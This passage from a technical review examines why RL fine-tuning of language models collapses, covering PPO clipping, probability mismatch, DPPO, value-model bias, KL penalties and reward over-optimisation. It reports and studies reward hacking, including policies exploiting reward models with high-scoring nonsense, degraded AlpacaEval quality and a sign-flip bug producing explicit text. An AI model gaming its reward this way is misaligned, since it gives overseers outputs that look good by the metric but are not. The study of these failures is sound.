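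All of this happened with a KL penalty in the reward. Ahmadian and colleagues write that optimising a reward model without one makes the text less coherent, so we can't tell from their result whether clipping alone would have kept it readable. They also judged the removal of clipping only by reward curves, and they say they did not study over-optimisation.

Their results include some rough measures of the finished models' text. On the dialogue task, the Llama model trained with the ordinary policy gradient averaged 39.1 tokens per answer, and the one trained with PPO averaged 16.5. A score for the variety of word pairs was slightly lower without PPO (0.54 against 0.60), but longer answers have more room for repetition. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the policy-gradient model's answers to the reference answers in 52.3 per cent of cases, and the PPO model's in 32.0 per cent. The two methods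 also estimated advantages differently, so clipping may not have caused any of these differences.

### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

The texts can also be off-policy because of the training-inference mismatch mentioned earlier, in which the generating program and the training program give the same token different probabilities. Rounding is one cause of this mismatch. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the next number above 20 is 20.125. If the two programs' logits for a token differ by that 0.125, the token's odds differ by a factor of e^0.125, or 1.13. Rare tokens produce most of the erratic ratios, because a token with a probability of 0.0001 then has a ratio of 1.13 before training has changed anything, while a token at 0.99 has a ratio of only 1.001.

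Mixture-of-experts models have a further problem because they send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts, and a small numerical difference can change which experts a token reaches. Some developers also compress the model to generate text faster. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) classes one common form of 4-bit compression as unsafe for generating training texts because it distorts the distribution they come from.

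Write μ for the generating program's probability, π_old for the training program's probability with the same parameters, and π for the probability after some updates. Then

$$\frac{\pi}{\mu} = \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}$$

The first factor on the right is the change due to the updates, and the second is the mismatch. Many open-source implementations clip only the first factor, because they recompute the old probabilities as described earlier. Suppose the generating program assigns a token a probability of 0.90, the training program assigns it 0.40, and a penalty lowers the training program's probability to 0.33. The recomputed ratio is 0.33/0.40, or 0.825, which is inside the usual range, but the full ratio is 0.33/0.90, or about 0.37, which is outside it.

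### Training on problems the model can already solve

Qi and colleagues tested whether a trust region is still needed when learning rates are as tiny as they are in such training, often around one millionth. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it was known to solve at least sometimes. A stable algorithm should eventually reach 100 per cent accuracy on these problems, so their difficulty can't explain a falling reward.

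In each round, the model wrote 8 answers to each of 64 problems, and the optimiser took four gradient steps on the 512 answers. Qi and colleagues trained in bfloat16 to bring out numerical instability.

| Method | What can stop an update | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient weighted by the ratio | Nothing | Mismatch grew, then the reward collapsed |
| CISPO | Nothing, though no weight exceeds 3 | Collapsed sooner |
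| MiniRL | Clipping against recomputed probabilities | Mismatch grew, then the reward collapsed |
| DPPO | An estimated divergence from the generating program's probabilities | Stable, with nearly perfect final reward |

DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimisation) is their own method. Its simplest version treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and any other token. The total variation distance is then the change in the sampled token's probability, |π − μ|. Once that exceeds a threshold, here 0.15, DPPO cancels any update that would increase it further. Another version uses the KL divergence with a threshold of 0.05.

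The strongest evidence about the mismatch comes from an experiment in which Qi and colleagues changed only the probabilities from which the stable KL version of DPPO measures divergence. When they used the recomputed probabilities, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed, so limiting updates helps little if the limit is measured from the wrong probabilities. Skipping the recomputation also reduces training compute by about a quarter.

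They also ran GRPO with clipping against the generating program's probabilities, and they do not list it among the methods that collapsed in this test. The experiment is therefore good evidence for having some limit and measuring it against the right probabilities, but weaker evidence against ordinary clipping.

### The few updates that caused the collapse

To find out which updates caused the collapse, Qi and colleagues started from the unlimited policy gradient and added the smallest restriction that would stabilise it. Training was stable when they cancelled an update only if the text had a negative advantage and the sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. Training still collapsed when they loosened the threshold to 0.8, or when they kept it at 0.5 but measured the fall from the recomputed probabilities.

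Updates beyond the 0.5 threshold never made up more than about 0.5 per cent of the total. The reward became more erratic as their share rose, and blocking them stopped the collapse, which suggests that they helped cause it and were not just correlated with it.

Qi and colleagues suggest that heavily penalising a token the model considers probable damages what the model has learned. That fits the earlier finding that penalising the most likely token raises the probability of every other token, even nonsensical ones. A policy damaged in this way might well write gibberish, but the experiment tracked reward and mismatch, not the quality of the text.

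Ordinary clipping would also have caught these updates if it had used the right anchor. A probability can't start above 1, so a fall of at least 0.5 always means a ratio of 0.5 or less, well below the lower limit of 0.8. MiniRL had the same lower limit and still failed, because its ratio left out the part of the fall that came from the mismatch.

### Loosening the limits for rare tokens

Qi and colleagues also tested how much clipping's tight limits on rare tokens hold back training. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems using GRPO with DAPO's clipping range of 0.8 to 1.28, then removed the limits for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below 0.1.

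| Limit removed for rare tokens | Effect on learning | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | Little gain in speed | Stayed high |
| Lower | Much faster at first, then the reward dropped | Collapsed |
| Both | Fast and stable | No collapse reported |

The entropy results agree with Park and colleagues' theorem that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. DAPO recommends loosening only the upper limit. Doing so preserved variety here, but most of the extra speed came from penalising rare tokens more freely, which was safe only when rare tokens could also be rewarded freely.

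Qi and colleagues listed the tokens that clipping affected most often in a 4-billion-parameter model after 50 steps. The lists include digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", and the researchers conclude that clipping interferes with tokens essential to reasoning. But the lists also include "the" and the comma, and they count occurrences without adjusting for how common each token is. They therefore show that clipping affects useful tokens, but not that it affects them disproportionately.

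Nothing here suggests that loosening the limits on rare tokens leads to nonsense. However, the reward came from checking the answer, and nonsensical tokens seldom raise that kind of reward. The result might be different with a reward model that gives strange strings high scores.

### Larger models, and a problem with the explanation

Qi and colleagues then compared DPPO with GRPO and CISPO in five larger setups, training Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 math problems. They took four or eight gradient steps per batch. This time every method used the generating program's probabilities as its anchor, and GRPO's clipping range was 0.8 to 1.27.

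Clipping sometimes failed to keep training stable even with the correct anchor. GRPO collapsed significantly on the 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, and its entropy became excessively high in all five setups. CISPO collapsed suddenly and completely on the 30-billion-parameter base model. DPPO stayed stable throughout and had better final results than GRPO in every setup.

The researchers also tried reducing the mismatch at its source with rollout router replay, which records which experts each token used during generation and makes the training program use the same ones. DPPO without router replay outperformed the other methods with it, and adding router replay improved DPPO further.

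Qi and colleagues argue that clipping is too strict with rare tokens and too lenient with likely ones, but their settings support only one of these two claims. The table shows how far a sampled token's probability can move before each rule stops pushing it further, using the thresholds from most of the larger runs.

| Old probability | Clipping, 0.8 to 1.27 | Total variation, 0.2 | KL divergence, 0.05 |
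|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008–0.0013 | 0–0.20 | 0–0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.08–0.13 | 0–0.30 | 0.03–0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.40–0.64 | 0.30–0.70 | 0.35–0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.72–1 | 0.70–1 | 0.78–0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.79–1 | 0.79–1 | 0.92–1 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the total-variation rule never stops a penalty on a likely token sooner than clipping does. It lets a token's probability fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which is the paper's example of clipping's leniency. The KL rule is stricter with likely tokens, but both versions of DPPO trained stably. Both are far looser than clipping with rare tokens, which is a more plausible source of their advantage than strictness with likely ones.

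The mismatch may make the ratios of rare tokens erratic, so that clipping cancels updates to them more or less arbitrarily. If clipping mostly cancels penalties, entropy should rise, as it did in the GRPO runs. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Like clipping, DPPO's simplest version measures only how much the probability of the sampled token changes, so it can miss changes among the other tokens. In the earlier example, where "blue" stays at 0.5 while "grey" takes nearly all of the probability of "green", it would detect no change. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens would detect it, but performed about the same in the one setup where Qi and colleagues compared the two versions.

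The total-variation limit would not stop a loop from becoming nearly permanent either, because raising the probability of each token in a repeated phrase from 0.9 to 0.999 changes it by only 0.099. The KL limit would stop the rise at about 0.97, but only until the next round, when the anchor moves.

### A faulty value model

PPO can also break down because its advantage estimates are wrong. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a model at ByteDance to solve AIME problems with long written reasoning. Almost as soon as training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy on held-out problems fell. The reward came from a rule-based check of the answer, which should not favour short solutions.

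The fault lay in the value model, the extra network with which PPO predicts the final reward from an unfinished text. PPO uses these predictions to give each token its own advantage:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l\left(r_{t+l} + V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\right)$$

Here V(s) is the predicted reward for the text so far, r is any reward received at that token, T is the length of the text, and λ determines how much weight later predictions get. Developers often set λ to 0.95 and start the value model as a copy of the reward model. But a reward model learns to score finished texts, and it tends to give lower scores to unfinished texts with more missing. The prediction therefore rises as the text gets longer, whether or not the reasoning is good.

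Suppose the value estimate rises by d per token. Ignoring the final reward, the last token gets an advantage of d, a token 20 places from the end gets 12.8d, and one 100 places from the end gets 19.9d. Training then favours early tokens over late ones, and Yuan and colleagues blame this bias for the answers getting shorter.

Another problem was that λ shrank the final reward before it reached earlier tokens. The reward is multiplied by λ once for each token it passes back through, so at 0.95 only 0.6 per cent of it reaches a token 100 places back, and practically none reaches a token 1,000 places back.

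The remedy was to train the value model on answers from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning, and to use a λ of 1 for the value model while keeping 0.95 for the policy. The AIME score rose from 5.6 to 49.0 with the same clipped objective. Clipping had limited each update in the original run, but the updates relied on biased advantage estimates. Yuan and colleagues measured length and accuracy, which don't show whether a short, wrong answer is readable.

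### Collapses in practitioners' runs

Verma reports several collapses under clipping in models trained on one or a few graphics processors. In one project, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and learning stalled. Raising the upper clipping limit, as in DAPO, delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Verma warns that a short test can end before the delayed decline appears, which makes the change look like a fix.

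A method called Clip-Cov worked better. For each token, it multiplies how far the token's probability is above average by how far its advantage is above average. The product is high for likely tokens that are rewarded and unlikely tokens that are penalised, the two cases in which an update lowers entropy. Clip-Cov cancels the updates to a small share of the tokens with high products, 0.02 per cent in this run. Entropy oscillated, then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750.

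A second project trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs, with a reward of 1 only if the repository's tests passed. The run used ordinary symmetric clipping and no KL penalty. Within 30 steps, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens. Almost every attempt failed, so most groups of attempts contributed no gradient, and only the few groups containing both successes and failures changed the policy.

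The next version did not collapse, but it added both Clip-Cov and a KL penalty, so we can't tell which one helped. A later version collapsed again at around step 20. The final one stayed stable for 146 steps but did not learn to fix more bugs. These accounts are based largely on single runs, and the logs cover entropy, reward and length. Four-token answers to a programming task are clearly broken, but Verma gives no count of loops or gibberish for these runs.

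### More updates per batch

If clipping makes it safe to reuse old texts, a model should tolerate more gradient steps on each batch. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the number of steps on programming problems, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model as Qi and colleagues. They compared one pass over each batch (two gradient steps) with three passes (six steps). Their software, verl, normally applies clipping, and the main runs had no KL penalty.

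Some runs rewarded the model for passing tests. Others rewarded its own confidence, which the researchers measured in four ways:

- "Token entropy" rewards low entropy at each position.
- "Trajectory entropy" rewards a high average log probability of the tokens written.
- "Probability disparity" rewards a wide gap between the two most likely tokens.
- "Self-certainty" rewards a distribution far from uniform.

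| Reward | Accuracy and length, one pass | Accuracy and length, three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | 15.4%, about 5,300 tokens | 17.7%, about 3,600 tokens |
| Token entropy | 13.9%, about 8,100 | 8.3%, about 8,170 |
| Probability disparity | 13.3%, about 8,180 | 14.2%, about 8,150 |
| Trajectory entropy | 13.9%, about 8,000 | 13.2%, about 1,340 |
| Self-certainty | 9.3%, about 610 | 9.2%, short |

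The figures are from the end of each run, and the runs had different lengths. Self-certainty, for example, reached its low point after about 200 steps with one pass and 103 with three. Output was limited to 8,192 tokens, so several of these models were writing until they reached the limit.

The token-entropy run with three passes got there fastest and ended with the lowest accuracy. Its accuracy peaked at step 20, and its entropy eventually fell to 0.007. A model that is almost certain of every token and never finishes is probably in a loop, which a confidence reward would favour because repeated text is easy to predict. Jin and colleagues report length, entropy and accuracy for the comparison of one and three passes, but not repetition. In their main comparison, repetition rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030 under the confidence rewards and stayed at 0.002 when the reward was passing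 tests.

The collapse did not always change answer length in the same direction. In the main comparison, which also used one pass, all four confidence rewards shortened the answers to between 731 and 1,049 tokens by step 100. Extra passes therefore don't reliably cause endless output, though they often make some kind of collapse happen sooner.

The same extra passes improved the model that had to pass tests, without causing it to collapse. Jin and colleagues used a "clip ratio" of 10 with these passes. This is probably verl's additional limit for penalised tokens, which is 3 by default. If so, the limit was looser than usual. Whether the runs improved or broke down depended on the reward.

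### Other ways to limit an update

Several newer methods replace PPO's fixed clipping range for each token. They differ mainly in what they measure and whether they cancel or weaken an update.

GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

GSPO applies its clipping limits to the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios. If one token in a 100-token answer has a ratio of 100 and the others have a ratio of 1, that mean is only 1.047. This keeps a single erratic token from dominating the calculation, which is useful in mixture-of-experts models. But the limits have to be much tighter than PPO's, and GSPO clips either the whole answer or none of it, so a large change at one token in a long answer can go unclipped. In Verma's runs on a mixture-of-experts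 model, GSPO reached a training reward of 0.617, while ordinary GRPO collapsed to −0.951. These rewards don't measure whether the text was repetitive or garbled.

CISPO keeps the gradient of every token and only caps its weight. With a cap of 3, a token whose ratio has reached 10 has its gradient multiplied by 3, and its probability continues to change. Rare tokens that PPO would clip therefore still contribute to the update, but CISPO does not limit where their probability ends up. Qi and colleagues found that capping the weights made both the unlimited policy gradient and MiniRL collapse sooner. They suspect that the cap mostly reduces the weight of rare tokens and so biases the update.

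*BandPO* still limits the ratio to a range, but derives that range from the token's old probability, so rare tokens get a wider one. It reports improvements over both fixed clipping and DAPO's range, and its results concern accuracy and entropy.

TROLL limits how far an update can move the next-token distribution, measured by KL divergence. It projects any distribution that exceeds the limit back to it, using only the most important tokens to save memory. This is closer to a true trust region than clipping, which cancels the gradient but doesn't bring back a distribution that has already moved too far. The TROLL paper reports faster and more stable training than with clipping on mathematics and code.

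CFPO (clipping-free policy optimisation) replaces the flat part of PPO's objective with a quadratic penalty on the ratio's distance from 1. Beyond a certain distance the objective falls, so the gradient pushes the ratio back toward 1. In reasoning tests, CFPO performed as well as clipping and remained stable for longer. In preference training, it reduced padding in answers.

Probability smoothing mixes the new policy with the old one before computing the ratio. With a mixing weight of α, a ratio of r becomes (1 − α)r + α, which is closer to 1. If the objective is this new ratio times the advantage, every gradient shrinks by a factor of 1 − α. This has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, and an optimiser that rescales its gradients would largely undo the shrinkage. Small models trained with smoothing nevertheless did better on school mathematics than models trained with clipped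 GRPO.

All of these methods measure change from the policy that generated the batch, so their reference point changes every round, as PPO's does. None of them limits the total distance from the starting model.

### How stale the data were

Removing clipping did no harm when the policy stayed close to the one that generated its training texts. In Ahmadian and colleagues' runs, the answers were short, the policy changed slowly, and the KL penalty limited its change further. Training without a limit collapsed in Qi and colleagues' runs, which used much longer answers, at least four steps per batch, and two programs that computed different probabilities for the same text. The collapses of unclipped training described in earlier sections, with plain REINFORCE on stale data and with a distilled Llama model, also fit this pattern.

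| Study | Source of stale data | What happened | What the comparison measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Small changes between rounds | Removing clipping did no harm | Reward |
| Qi and colleagues, small model | Four steps per batch, plus mismatch | Training collapsed without a correctly anchored limit | Reward and mismatch |
| Qi and colleagues, larger models | Four or eight steps per batch, plus mismatch | GRPO collapsed in one of five setups despite clipping | Reward, accuracy, length, entropy and mismatch |
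| Jin and colleagues | Two or six steps per batch | More steps helped with tests as the reward, and often sped up collapse with confidence as the reward | Accuracy, length and entropy |
| Yuan and colleagues | Not the main problem | PPO collapsed despite clipping, until the value model was fixed | Length and accuracy |
| Verma, software bugs | Not isolated | GRPO collapsed despite clipping | Entropy, reward and length |

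Staleness can't explain the last three rows by itself. Even when the policy has just written the text, a biased value model gives wrong advantages and a confidence reward favours near-certain text. None of these studies counted loops or gibberish with and without clipping while keeping everything else the same. The evidence that clipping prevents degenerate text is therefore indirect. Clipping can prevent some training collapses, and a collapsing model may produce such text.

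### A better limit with a learned reward

Qi and colleagues also tested DPPO's better trust region with a reward that can be exploited. They used DPPO and a reward model to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general requests, and compared it with the same model trained by GRPO.

| Training step | Reward with GRPO | Reward with DPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 36.70 | 51.32 |
| 450 | 45.24 | 70.27 |

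At step 150, the higher reward coincided with better answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges each answer against one from a standard competitor, the DPPO model won 80.9 per cent of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 77.1 per cent for the GRPO model and 59.4 per cent for the original model.

Later versions scored lower on AlpacaEval even though their reward was higher, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. They therefore reported results for the model from step 150. DPPO had made the reward rise faster and more steadily, but it did not stop the policy from going past the point where the reward model's scores stopped tracking quality.

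## The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers usually keep a language model near its starting point with a KL penalty, which grows as the model diverges from a reference model. The reference model stays fixed, unlike the sampling policy used in clipping, so many small changes add up to a large penalty. In the earlier example of 35 rounds of clipped updates, the token ended up 591 times as probable as under the reference model.

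### The penalised reward

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on this reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here r is the score, π_ref is the reference model and β is the number of reward points subtracted per nat of drift. The second term, averaged over the policy's own texts, is β times the KL divergence. To calculate this term, the software runs the reference model on each text the policy has written and compares the two models' probabilities token by token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token adds 0.69 nats, which subtracts 0.07 points from the reward when β is 0.1.

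The penalty can also move a policy back towards the starting model. When all the answers to a prompt earn the same score, a clipped objective has no gradient, but the penalty still lowers the probability of texts that have become more likely than they were at the start.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts, which helps explain GPT-2's behaviour:

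$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The first part rewards variety, and the second rewards texts to which the reference model assigns high probability. The entropy bonus in the GPT-2 experiment supplied only the first part, and the model wrote varied gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the second part for coherence and relevance, because they asked people to judge only the style of the text.

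Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference model. In some experiments, the researchers therefore set a target distance and adjusted β after each batch, raising it when the policy was too far from the reference model and lowering it when the policy was too close. Each adjustment changed β by at most 2 per cent, so doubling it took at least 35 batches.

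### What the penalty does to the optimum

Without a penalty, the best policy writes only the top-scoring text. With one, as Korbak and colleagues explain, the best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, substitute it into the penalised objective, which then becomes

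$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the trained policy as the posterior. Halving β squares the evidence factor, as if the same evidence were counted twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes training without a penalty as an infinite update, in which the evidence completely overwhelms the prior.

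We can now finish the example of the fluent answer and the nonsense string. The reference model writes the answer with a probability of 0.01 and the string with a probability of 10^-12, and their rewards are 2 and 8. Suppose every other response has a reward of 0. The best policy then depends on β as follows:

| β | Fluent answer | Nonsense string | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.0000003% | 93% |
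| 0.5 | 36% | 0.0006% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 4% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 72% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 99.9% | Almost none |

The string becomes more probable than the answer when its 6-point lead, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of the ratio between their starting probabilities. That ratio is 10^10, and its logarithm is 23.0, so this happens when β is below 6/23.0, or about 0.26. If the string had started at 10^-100, the threshold would be 0.027. Starting probabilities can therefore affect which text is more probable at the optimum, though they had no effect on the optimum under the reward alone.

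The table also suggests that there may be little room for error, since the policy mostly writes the good answer at 0.3 but almost nothing but nonsense at 0.2. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the penalised optimum gives every option some probability, but that optimum can still put 99.9 per cent on one string, which is a collapse for any practical purpose. The paper's conclusion that the penalty prevents mode collapse is therefore true only if collapse means that some options have zero probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* more accurately describes the penalty as a counterforce that needs careful tuning.

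No value of β is safe for every reward, because doubling all the scores has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward models to give the reference model's texts a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1. They used a β of 0.03 for Reddit summaries. With that β, a score 6 points higher offsets a difference of 200 nats in log probability.

However, their summaries did not turn into gibberish. In practice, a training run may stop long before the policy reaches its optimum, and the team's sentiment-trained policies were still well short of their optima after two million continuations.

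### An accident with the sign of the reward

A programming error at OpenAI showed that the KL penalty can keep a model's text natural without stopping the model from learning to write what people dislike. While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations people liked least. They write that such a mistake would normally produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language.

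The instructions told the human judges to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

The penalty kept the text fluent while the reward determined its content. Milder failures followed the same pattern when the sign was correct. In the team's summarisation experiments, a policy trained with the penalty copied whole, readable sentences from news articles 98 per cent of the time. Copying made the summaries accurate, and the researchers suspect it also suited judges who were checking quickly.

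### Clipped PPO with and without a penalty

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of the two safeguards, testing many variants of PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. Ordinary PPO with clipping led to "pattern collapse", in which the policy learned patterns that earned unusually high scores, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged its answers to be better. The answers became longer and the model became more certain of each next token. The training loss converged smoothly, so it did not reveal the collapse.

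Limiting extreme rewards or advantages helped for a while, but the same warning signs kept rising slowly, and the researchers expected these runs to collapse too if training continued. Of the constraints on the policy itself that they then compared, only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus gave lasting stability. They recommended the KL penalty because the entropy bonus was very sensitive to its settings and had no clear benefit over it.

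Another of their variants seems to have measured PPO's probability ratio from the reference model instead of the sampling policy. This caused only some fluctuation late in training. Adding a KL penalty made training even more stable but left the final model worse, as one would expect from a limit that applies to the whole run.

The strength of the penalty probably matters. Zheng and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05, and they note that Anthropic had found little effect with 0.001. Training with their final recipe, which combined the penalty with several other measures, stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

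The study is good evidence that clipping alone did not stop a policy from exploiting its reward model. It is weaker evidence about repetitive loops, because the researchers describe fixed patterns without counting repeated phrases, and they applied a repetition penalty when generating answers for their final evaluation.

### Does the penalty do more than stopping early?

Developers could stop training before a policy drifts far enough to get worse, instead of penalizing the drift. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two approaches in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human judges, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then trained policies to score well on those smaller models.

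As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the reward model, the curve was

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

According to this formula, the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value when d is e times that large. The KL divergence is then about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

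Adding a KL penalty raised the policy's score on the small reward model but did not change its score on the gold one at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point, much as stopping training early would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

They also observed that PPO's limit on change from a recent policy, which indirectly slows the total drift, seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, though they don't know why. Even so, without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

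*Conditioning Predictive Models* replies that stopping at a chosen KL divergence is a form of KL regularisation, and that policies trained with a penalty must differ from those trained without one, since they earn more reward at the same KL divergence. Neither point shows that the penalised policies wrote better text. In practice, early stopping requires someone to notice when quality peaks, while a penalty requires choosing a suitable β in advance.

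The rise and fall also occurs with methods other than PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and the formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

### When a few texts have enormous scores

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that larger errors become rarer only slowly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. Such a policy writes normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces a text with an enormous score.

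Suppose the reference model's average score is 0 and its chance of writing a text that scores above t is 1/t³. The policy raises that chance to 10/t, which adds more than 10 points to its average reward. The cost falls as t grows:

| Score t | Reference model's chance of exceeding it | Policy's chance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-9 | 1% | 0.15 nats |
| 100,000 | 10^-15 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats |
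| 10,000,000 | 10^-21 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats |

If the reference model's chance were e^(−t) instead, which counts as a light tail, the same trick would produce a divergence of about 10 nats from the reference model, however large t was.

This failure would look quite different from GPT-2's string of adverbs. Nearly every answer would be as good as before training, and perhaps one in 10,000 would be nonsense. Developers who read a few samples would see no improvement, but probably no gibberish either.

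Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. The best string they found in a search for high scores got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. But it was so improbable that a model writing it 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the starting model by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points. A more powerful search might find worse cases. The gibberish that later scored far above GPT-5's answers shows that extreme scores exist, but it doesn't show that a model could reach them with little enough divergence for the reward to outweigh a penalty.

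Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty keeps improving the text if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall, probably because errors and quality are related, since the strings that a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors.

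### Training without a penalty, and better rewards

Some runs have worked without the penalty. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) used clipped PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with LoRA. This method freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, in this case 0.2 per cent of the total. Language models then compared the answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The model trained with the standard KL penalty won 46.7 per cent of comparisons, and the one trained without a penalty won 48.2 per cent.

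The researchers suspect that freezing most of the weights itself limits drift, but this remains a guess because they lacked the resources to train the full model without a penalty. The runs were also short, with the main results taken from step 100. Across their experiments, win rates were best when the model had drifted 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token from its starting point, and they dropped significantly beyond that. The model that wrote the garbled Reddit summaries described earlier had drifted about 5 nats per token. The LoRA result therefore shows that a short run can do without the penalty, and the researchers warn that clipping still permits reward hacking after enough rounds.

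Another approach is to make the reward harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. As the reward, they used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose the models score a nonsense string 8, 2, 1, 0 and −1, and a fluent answer between 1.8 and 2.2. Both average 2, but their lowest scores are −1 and 1.8, so using the lowest score ranks the fluent answer well above the nonsense.

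With PPO, the ensembles alone only reduced over-optimisation. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, and the resulting policy was significantly worse. The two safeguards complement each other because an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share, and models trained on the same comparisons probably share many.

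*Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF* drops the penalty and instead fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic. It reports that a policy trained with this reward model performed well despite a high KL divergence from the starting model. Drift is therefore not harmful in itself, and the penalty is useful mainly because ordinary reward models become unreliable on text far from their training texts.

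### Is the penalty weak against loops?

A KL penalty may do little against a loop that has already begun, because further repetition is probable under the reference model too. This is an inference from how the penalty works, since none of the experiments described here isolates the effect.

The table shows the KL divergence of a policy that always writes the same 1,000 tokens, for three different texts and with illustrative probabilities:

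| Text | Reference model's probability for each token | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | About 1 in 22,000 | 10,000 nats |
| Varied, fluent prose | 0.3 | 1,204 nats |
| A ten-token phrase, 100 times | 0.05 in the first copy, 0.5 in the second, 0.8 in the third, then 0.99 | 49 nats |

Most of the penalty for a loop comes from its first copy. Each copy after the third adds only 0.1 nats, or 0.005 points when β is 0.05. The penalty does not favour loops over normal writing, because a policy that matched the reference model would incur none. But it is smaller for a loop than for most other single texts a policy could collapse onto.

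The penalty can even make it harder to learn to leave a loop. Suppose the reference model would continue the loop with probability 0.99, and training teaches the policy to leave half the time. That change adds 1.6 nats of KL divergence at that position. The reward would outweigh the resulting penalty if it clearly penalised repetition, but not if it ignored repetition. In extreme cases, an overconfident reference can disrupt training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found in control tasks that the penalty and its gradients exploded as the reference policy became nearly certain of its actions.

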